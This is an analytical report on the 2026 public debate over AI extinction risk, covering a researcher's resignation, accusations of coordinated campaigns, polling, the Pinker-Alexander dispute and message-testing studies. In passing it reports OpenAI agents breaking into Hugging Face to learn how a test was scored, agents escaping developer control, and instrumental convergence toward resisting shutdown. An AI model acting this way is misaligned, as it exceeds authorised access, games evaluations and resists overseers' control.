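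If governments gave METR power over AI companies, the public would be entitled to know who paid and influenced it. The chief executive's opinion on immigration has no bearing on how METR evaluates those companies, so a better question would be how close METR is to them. Joe Benton, who had been on Britain's mathematical olympiad team with Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August. Such moves could make an evaluator reluctant to criticise former colleagues, or better able to spot what they are hiding.

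### The OpenAI shares

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, as he had disclosed in September. They became controversial on 9 November, when the political scientist Robert Reich asked him at Stanford why he hadn't given them up. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and agreed that it was "blood money". NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he also said he would donate the money if he thought that would change anything. When Reich pressed him about his credibility, Coxon suggested that Reich could stop asking.

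According to an AFP report in The Standard (2026), people mocked him on social media, and a few days later he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, though he didn't say which ones.

Coxon's shares gave him a reason to keep quiet rather than raise the alarm, since a slowdown would probably make OpenAI less valuable. But they raise a question about his consistency, because he stood to profit from work he called a gamble with human lives. His pledge resolves this if he keeps it, though it will also let critics say he is funding the movement that made him famous.

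At Stanford he also expressed doubt about his tactics, saying he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might have had more influence by staying to do safety research. Ten days later he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters wanted a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He warned that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027.

### The case that the warnings were a campaign

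Muse details the evidence for an organised campaign. The Wall Street Journal published its story about the resignation at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so someone must have briefed the newspaper in advance. Three people who work on AI policy shared his first post within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person to share it with a comment worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of such work.

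Muse then traces the funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended grants of $516,000 to Encode and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project in 2025. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence five days before the resignation, and Sanders cited Coxon in support of it the morning after he resigned.

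Some of this is well founded. Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. He also arranged an interview with a national newspaper. People with experience of publicity therefore helped with his announcement, and news reports that presented it as sudden and unexpected were incomplete.

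The timing is weaker evidence than Muse thinks. He doubts that three advocates happened to be watching an obscure account at 8 p.m., but he also says the Journal's story had been online for 18 minutes, and people who follow AI news for a living could have gone looking for the posts. A handful of advocates also cannot explain more than 100 million views. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) lists others who reacted with alarm, including the billionaire Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Alex Berenson, a writer best known for attacking Covid vaccines.

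Tallinn's fund helped pay for the organisations through grants, which is a reason to check the organisations' claims. Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is also an odd motive for the campaign, because some of the groups want a pause or a ban that would hurt the company. As for the bill, neither Sacks nor Muse claims that Sanders planned the resignation. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had already convinced Casar.

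A different case gives the accelerationists better evidence of a disguised campaign. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* defends its earlier investigation of Humans First, an "America First" group that protests against data centres. The investigation reported that a small network of effective altruists in San Francisco had founded and funded the group, recruited conservatives to front it and kept control behind the scenes. By the Dossier's account, a New Republic columnist replied that the activists had helped start the group and then handed it over, which she considered honest coalition-building. In both versions, outsiders helped start the group. Supporters who thought it was a spontaneous conservative movement would have wanted to know that, even if they shared its aims.

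### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project director whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, directed the accusation back at the accusers. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that attacked risk advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

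Johnston attributes much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He names Andreessen Horowitz, the super PAC network Leading the Future, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and the All-In podcast. He asks whether they were running a coordinated campaign against regulation.

His data aren't enough to answer that question. He chose the accounts because they were pushing the narrative, so the share with industry ties is weak evidence about critics of AI safety in general. This choice may also have produced part of the rise, because a researcher who chooses accounts because they attacked risk advocates in September will find many attacks that month, even if the accounts' owners have no connection to one another.

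An uncoordinated reaction to big news could also produce a simultaneous rise. Newspapers began covering AI risk heavily in the same week, and nobody infers that their editors coordinated. Johnston himself suggests that Amodei's essay prompted the attacks on METR. He did not collect a matching sample of risk advocates, who would probably show a rise at least as steep, given that Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo responded in less than 15 minutes.

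The nine categories also mix abuse with argument. One is the view that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Even if that view is wrong, it is a policy position, and counting it as an attack makes the backlash look more personal than it was.

Evidence of coordination would include payments for posts, shared drafts or instructions. Johnston (2026) had come closer to this in January with *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, which pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, all opposing a bill to keep advanced chips from China. Similar posts are better evidence of coordination than similar dates, though people also copy each other without being paid.

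The September analysis shows that organisations with a financial or political stake were prominent in the backlash, which suggests it was not simply a spontaneous public reaction. Johnston also reports heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by a few on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype.

He has a stake too, because he campaigns for stricter rules and gains if the public distrusts their opponents. He concedes that well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism. The organisations he names don't seem to have answered the analysis publicly, though Sacks makes much the same charge against Coxon's backers. If each side is right about the other's funding, both were running campaigns.

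### What the polls found before and after

The clearest change was in AI's salience, or how high the public ranks it among issues. David Shor of Blue Rose Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, said in September that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before. AI now ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, up from 29th earlier in 2026.

Opinions of AI changed less. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about the same size, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

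Comparisons over a longer period are harder because pollsters changed the question. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) provide baselines from before the resignation. Polls from the weeks after it include the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a Politico poll described by Blaze Media, and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

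| Date and pollster | Question | For slower development | Against | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, YouGov for AIPI | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% | 8% | Axios |
| 2025, Axios Harris | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance quickly despite errors | 77% | 23% | The Daily Beast |
| 13–15 September 2026, Public First for Politico | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% | 31% | Blaze Media |
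| To 20 September 2026, Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% | 13% | The Straits Times |
| Published 8 October 2026, AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, or too slowly | 64% | 8% (27% "about right") | Los Angeles Times |

(The Public First in the table is a London research firm, not the super PAC network.)

Support for slowing AI is unlikely to have fallen after Coxon's warning, even though the later figure is lower. A pause is more drastic than slowing down, and about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer. The table suggests that most Americans preferred caution long before September 2026. AIPI favours caution, but the Axios Harris poll also found this preference.

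Fear for human survival was also already common. In 2023, about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans told AIPI's pollster that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In September 2026, 64% told Blue Rose that such a threat was at least somewhat likely, and 63% in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned about the threat. None of these results suggests a large increase since 2023, so the events of September may have made people think about AI more often without making many more of them afraid.

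In 2023, 56% of voters wanted a federal agency for AI, while 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards. The rise may be due to wording, because a standard sounds less burdensome than a new agency. Worried people also did not necessarily want AI stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 16–18 September in which very few did, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

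The parties may have moved apart on how fast AI should develop. In June 2024, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing ahead, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. In the Politico poll, 58% of people on the left and 44% on the right wanted a pause. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Attacks on AI safety as a left-wing cause and Trump's opposition to a slowdown could each have produced such a gap. The gap may have opened before September, since nobody had asked the same questions earlier in the summer.

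Too much happened at once for anyone to isolate the effect of Coxon's posts. Two days before them, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* notes. Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan was also circulating, and Amodei's essay appeared four days after the posts. Coxon also cited the Hugging Face break-in as a warning, so part of his effect depended on an incident people already knew about.

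The backlash's effect is equally hard to measure. It began within days, before most of the polls, and could have either lowered or raised public worry. Some people may have become less worried after reading that Coxon's supporters had wealthy backers, while others may have heard of him only because Sacks attacked him. A pollster could have separated these groups by asking the same people, before and after, what they had seen and what they thought. The published polls show only what the public believed after seeing some mixture of news about the resignation and the backlash.

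## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander: a dispute over arguments and manners

Many of the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation came from people with money or political goals at stake. Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander mainly had reputations to defend. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had dismissed the fear of superintelligence in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander, a blogger, had co-written "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in which AI may exterminate humanity. The two argued from September to November 2026, mostly in long open letters.

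### The challenge and the refusal

The quarrel began with Pinker's social media posts, which Alexander complained ridiculed people who fear AI or shared other people's ridicule. On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate.

Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who buys a ticket. In the only one he had taken part in, an opponent opened by calling his hair effeminate. He also thought bets should be about predictions people can check, not about which speaker an audience prefers.

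Alexander replied with his own open letter and conceded the main point, that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one so he could read Pinker's words back to him on stage and watch him "squirm". That makes Pinker's refusal look sensible. In the podcast episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira still discussed whether Pinker owes his opponents a debate. Someone who publicly ridicules a position owes its holders an answer to their arguments, but a written answer is enough, and readers can check it more easily.

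### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Pinker's first argument is that doomsday scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that increases from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is instead a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He also argues that no system can know more about the world than it can learn by observation and experiment.

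Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the word means exactly. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still, and thinks AI will at some point pass humans if this continues. He also cites research showing that different abilities tend to go together. In people, psychologists call this pattern *g*, and IQ tests measure it. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Among AI models, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, so a model that translates well will usually also be good at software engineering.

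His evidence includes a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size isn't a single quantity. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, and a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one only in some ways. Yet a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. In the same way, "more intelligent" can be clear in extreme cases even if it is vague in close ones.

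This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence can't be compared, but it doesn't show that AI will reach the extreme. The 80% figure describes how existing models differ from one another, and they could all stop improving below the best humans at some important task. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect this just before AI reaches human level. He is right that Pinker needs a reason to think it will level off there. But not knowing where progress will level off also gives Alexander less basis for saying how soon AI will pass humans.

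The research on *g* does not address the second half of Pinker's argument. An AI could beat every scientist on every written test and still need months of laboratory work to learn whether a new virus spreads. Hanania's *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* presents emails with Pinker that grew out of a related idea, that intelligence has diminishing returns. If it does, each further gain in ability would give an AI less additional power over the world.

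These limits would slow a superintelligence down, which matters if people use the time, but they wouldn't necessarily make it safe. Human scientists also depend on experiments, and they built nuclear weapons. The extinction argument requires only an AI that is much better than its opponents at learning and planning, so Pinker's standard of "perfect omniscience" is too high.

### Dominance, recklessness and human control

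Pinker also argues that the story of the paperclip machine confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) summarises this part of his September letter and notes that the story also assumes a machine that pursues one goal fanatically. *Enlightenment Now* had made the underlying point that being clever is different from wanting something. Humans evolved to compete for status and mates, but nobody has to build those drives into a computer.

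Most risk advocates agree that intelligence and goals are separate, and argue that intelligence therefore doesn't bring decency any more than it brings a wish for power. Their case depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The paperclip machine takes over factories to make paperclips, even though ruling people isn't one of its goals. OpenAI's agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face for a similar reason, since they were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored.

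Pinker's objection refutes the claim that a clever machine must become a tyrant, but it doesn't address the standard argument. His doubt that a system would pursue a single goal is more useful. A system that balances many instructions, including instructions to stop and ask, may never have a reason to seize anything. Whether developers can reliably train such a system is a factual question, and it is close to what the two sides disagree about.

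According to IT Home, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and that he hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission weakens an argument he made in 2018, when he found it absurd that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. That argument relied on developers being careful, and he now thinks many are not.

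Pinker draws a different lesson from the recklessness. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he wants careful engineering backed by independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned, and concludes that they differ only about the nature of the machine. That difference matters in practice, because human control is a good remedy if it keeps working as systems become more capable, and Alexander wants to slow down because he doubts that it will.

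### The November reply

Pinker (2026) published his long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. Its first section is titled "Really? Really?", the words Alexander had wanted to say to him on stage. It opens with a passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors.

Alexander put his name to the scenario, so Pinker is entitled to hold him to it. But the passage comes from one of two alternative endings, and Pinker's treatment of the date is misleading. He writes that Alexander hasn't dated the extinction of humanity, then immediately says that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the authors' most likely year. That was their most likely year for the arrival of AI with general human-level ability, but a reader could easily think they expected everyone to die then. The passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.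 Pinker does mention that their median dates were later.

Pinker then reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at one in five and, another time, at one in three, and observes that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison shows how large Alexander's estimates are but gives no reason to think them wrong. Robbins quotes a sharper criticism from the essay, that such estimates are "moods with decimal points". The gap between Alexander's two figures partly supports this, because nobody has measured the probability and his judgement varies. But Pinker also implies a very low probability when he calls a scenario "preposterous", and he hasn't measured it either.

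Pinker held to his position that intelligence is a mechanism, and Robbins gave him a point for this but took off half a point for length. Four days after the essay appeared, Pinker was a guest on the podcast of Michael Shermer, the editor of *Skeptic* magazine. According to its description, the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), covers whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means and where the probabilities come from. Alexander doesn't seem to have published a reply to the November essay by then.

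### The quarrel about conduct

Alexander accused Pinker of making or sharing personal attacks on people who fear AI. The table lists them alongside Alexander's own remarks about Pinker. For each man's remarks, the last column gives what the remark would show if it were true.

| Remark | Target | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| They fear AI only because they are male | Risk advocates | Why they worry, but not whether they are right |
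| Their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy | Risk advocates | Nothing about arguments that readers can check |
| Their beliefs are insensitive to people worried about near-term AI risks | Risk advocates | A moral fault, but not a low risk of extinction |
| They are paranoid | Risk advocates | That their fears are excessive, which the critic must show first |
| They should be laughed out of the room | Risk advocates | Nothing, since it recommends ridicule instead of an answer |
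| His public writing on AI is "dishonorable" | Pinker | That he treats opponents badly, but not that his arguments fail |
| He uses "every other dirty attack he can think of" | Pinker | That he acts in bad faith, which the listed remarks can't establish |

Pinker defended himself by saying that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person", and described his main contribution as a set of arguments. He stood by calling most doomsday scenarios preposterous but apologised for any "inadvertent offence". He said he greatly admired Alexander and had never criticised or publicly disagreed with him.

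The distinction between ideas and people clears Pinker of the charge about "preposterous", because that word describes a scenario. It doesn't cover "paranoid" or the remarks about men and lifestyles. The fact that he never named Alexander doesn't help him either, because Alexander was complaining about what Pinker had said and shared about a whole group. Someone who mainly contributes arguments can also pass on insults. Sharing a post is less serious than writing it, but someone with a large audience who shares an insult without objecting to it is partly responsible for it.

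Alexander was ruder to Pinker personally. He joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and he announced a section of his letter about Pinker's honour, separate from his answers to the arguments. He had given better advice years earlier, in a passage on the quotations page *Steven Pinker*, where he mocked people who had "lost all respect" for Pinker over AI. Pinker was not their father or youth pastor, he wrote, but a "black box" that produces ideas for others to evaluate. Alexander can hold that view and still object to how Pinker treats people, but by his own standard, nothing he says about Pinker's honour should affect anyone's opinion of Pinker's arguments.

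### Explaining a belief by psychology or loyalty

Pinker had linked fear of AI to a social group well before this dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people who worry about AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He described the habit as starting with a few assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another".

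The complaint about the habit is an argument, and the math gives it some support. If a prediction needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). People who find each step plausible often overestimate the chance that all of them are true. Still, 33% is the top of Alexander's range and is not negligible. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster, and other separate routes would raise the total.

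The remark about membership adds nothing to this. It suggests that people believe in the danger because their friends do, which could be tested. If loyalty explained the belief, the belief should be rare among well-informed people outside the group. Hinton is a counterexample, since he spent his career in academic computer science and at Google. The belief could also lead to membership, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to join a community that discusses it.

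Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* offers another psychological explanation. It argues that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of "super-smart men (it's always men)" whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that these men now believe the myth themselves. This may explain why interviewers accept their claims so readily, and it is a good reason for journalists to ask harder questions. But the article also says the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities, though vain engineers can still be right about what their machines will do.

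### When failed predictions are fair evidence

In his letter, Alexander also says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more capable, and was wrong each time. Aaronson gives an independent account of the 2022 episode in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. At the time, language models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get them right, Pinker guessed they wouldn't, and GPT-4 could do them.

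A speaker's past predictions are fair evidence when the speaker asks others to rely on their judgement about the same kind of question. The predictions should be clear enough to be proved wrong, and the critic should count the successes too. By this standard, the trophy example is good evidence against Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The 2023 example is weaker because Pinker wrote that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially", and AI could improve a great deal without doing that. None of the three predictions concerned what goals a capable AI would have, so they don't count against his argument about dominance. Before Alexander's letter appeared, Pinker had also admitted underestimating language models.

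Critics make the same move against risk advocates. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock's verdict that doomers' predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong". The quoted passage doesn't count the predictions, and its main example is an event doomers failed to foresee, the attempt by Pete Hegseth's Defense Department to override Anthropic's limits on military use. That is a real oversight for people who advise governments, but failing to predict an event is different from making a false prediction. A complete count would also include warnings that came true, such as agents escaping a developer's control.

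Predictions of extinction are especially hard to score. Suppose one person puts the risk at 3% a year and another puts it at zero. The first gives humanity about a 91% chance of surviving the next three years, and the second gives it 100%. If humanity survives those years, that favours the second person's estimate only slightly. It would be strong evidence against someone who had been sure of extinction within three years.

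"AI 2027" is easier to test because it also describes what AI will be able to do along the way. If 2027 passes without AI of general human-level ability, "AI 2027" will have missed its most likely date. That would be mild evidence against it if, for example, it had given that year a 20% chance, leaving an 80% chance of a different year. A fair critic would score all the forecast dates, including the later medians.

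### A structured alternative

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict events more accurately, ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. Half of the 22 participants were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with outstanding records in prediction tournaments. For eight weeks they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about how much risk AI poses by 2100.

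The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

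The researchers found moderate evidence that the groups differed about the longer-term future and in their basic outlook on how the world works. They also found moderate evidence that the gap wasn't caused by misunderstandings or by different expectations for the next few years. Twenty-two volunteers can't represent everyone who argues about AI, and the project ended before the incidents of 2026. But the two groups' figures show that people with good forecasting records can closely study the argument that AI could cause human extinction and remain close to Pinker's view, and that the sceptics' objections didn't remove the experts' worry.

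Better manners would therefore probably not have brought Pinker and Alexander to agree. A project like the institute's would have asked each of them to say in advance what would change his mind, which is close to the checkable bet Pinker said he preferred. It might also have revealed more common ground. The institute asked participants how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median sceptic said 30% and the median worried participant said 40%.

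## What experiments show about messages, messengers and personal attacks

Campaigners on both sides guess at what persuades the public. MIRI thinks people respond to certainty, moderates think certainty puts them off, and the strategists at Leading the Future chose to attack Alex Bores over deportations instead of AI. Researchers have tested some such guesses by showing people messages and recording their reactions. The most informative tests assign messages at random and include a control group. Many tests of AI messages lack one or both, and risk advocates ran several of those tests.

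### Ranking six themes

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the marketing group whose research found that existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI, tested messages on a sample of 1,063 Americans, weighted to match the population. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and the least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

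Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People tended to choose the other three themes as least compelling, and extinction came last. According to the paper's abstract, extinction did worst "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

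Forcing people to choose between messages avoids a problem with ratings, which is that many people rate everything highly. But a ranking shows only which message did better, not whether any of them worked. Suppose a message about jobs would make someone 12% more likely to sign a petition and one about extinction would make them 10% more likely. The extinction message would lose every time despite working nearly as well. The ranking would look the same if neither message had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after, and had no control group.

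The aim was to learn which messages would make people act, for example by contacting a representative. Choosing a message in a survey is weak evidence that it would make someone act. One reason for doubt comes from Seismic's focus groups, where participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics because they thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

Each theme also had only three messages. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, people would have chosen mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Extinction may likewise have come last partly because of how its three messages were worded, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that jobs and children did well however they phrased the messages.

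They explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to what they can connect with their own lives. These tendencies are established in other fields, but the authors concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in arguments about AI. They also cite Google searches. Interest in "AI extinction" peaked when the Statement on AI Risk appeared and remained low, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The events of September 2026 fit this account less well, because AI rose in the public's priorities during a week dominated by warnings of extinction.

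The authors are campaigners who want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, and they recommend pursuing this by talking to the public about jobs and children. They hope that safety tests, audits and liability rules introduced for everyday harms would also cover catastrophic ones, but they admit that a campaign might achieve only minor measures such as age limits for chatbots. The strategy also raises a question of honesty, because a parent who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots should be able to find out that its organisers mainly want to prevent extinction.

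### Company heads and a real break-in

In the summer of 2026, a different research project found a way to make people take catastrophic risks seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. The script was meant to begin with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then move on to catastrophes and finish with proposed laws.

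In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophes. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, on 13 and 20 August, more details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story, which most participants had not heard. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

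A real event could plausibly persuade people who distrust AI executives, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have contributed, as could differences in who attended.

Engagious does not give scores, the number of participants, or the name of the client who paid for the groups. The client probably had a side, since the summary recommends a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" and lists the laws to ask for.

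The groups also heard a "techno-optimistic" script that promised rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants didn't believe many of these promises, which resemble Andreessen's. This is some evidence that the accelerationists' favourite message is unpersuasive, but Engagious calls the script's arguments weak, and an accelerationist might have written better ones.

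Participants supported all six proposed laws whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures, such as an emergency switch to turn off an AI system. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found similar support on a much larger scale. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical rules for AI. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first, and left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation. If most people already want rules, a better message may be less useful for winning them over than for making them care enough to vote on the subject.

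### Fear, victims and arguments

Accelerationists often accuse risk advocates of spreading fear, and some risk advocates worry that fear repels people. A master's student tested whether it does by randomly dividing 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about how criminals might misuse powerful AI, or how people might lose control of it. One dealt only with the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

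The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest score on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, apparently because readers found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

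These results give some support to both sides of the argument over MIRI's tone. Frightening people may help a speaker who wants a pause, and offering hope does not seem to hurt one who wants a regulator. But the student wrote only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in more than emotion. The student, who advised readers to be cautious, also measured many outcomes without firm predictions, so a few of the findings are likely to be due to chance.

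*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a project led by the honours student Tabi Ward, which gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a danger from AI, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim, and others described the same problem with statistics. All of them increased concern, but those about one victim increased it more, and readers found them more vivid.

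Most of these stories were about harm that AI already does, so they seem to support Seismic's advice. But the most compelling story, and the only hypothetical one, was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. People may be able to picture a danger that hasn't happened yet. Extinction is still harder to convey through a story, because a story about one victim leaves out the scale, and a detailed account of how everyone dies can sound less believable than a vague one.

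Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, surveyed 500 people before and after they read an article or watched a video, such as a news item about Stephen Hawking's fears. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles. Georgiadis works for the Existential Risk Observatory, which aims to raise public awareness of such risks and so has an interest in finding a large effect.

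A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. People who are asked the same question again just after watching a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows why this matters. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered", showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%.

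One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It still raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling, so some of the changes people reported were probably noise. Georgiadis's study had no comparable decoy, so nobody can tell how much of the increase in that study came from the articles and videos.

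AI Impacts also found signs, by accident, that counterarguments can reverse an argument's effect. Its first, smaller poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, though they often said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on balance. It describes the polls as "small and scrappy", and nobody has repeated them more carefully. But if the pattern is real, experiments that show people only one side exaggerate the effect a message has in a public dispute, where the other side usually replies.

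### Who delivers the message

Since the Statement on AI Risk, risk advocates have appealed to experts more than to almost anything else. But in AI Impacts' main poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst, below even the decoy about music. The wording may explain this. Participants read that experts give extinction a chance of, for example, 5%, but their own initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Citing experts can reassure people who were more worried than the experts are. As a reader of the results pointed out, someone who had answered 24% could reasonably lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%.

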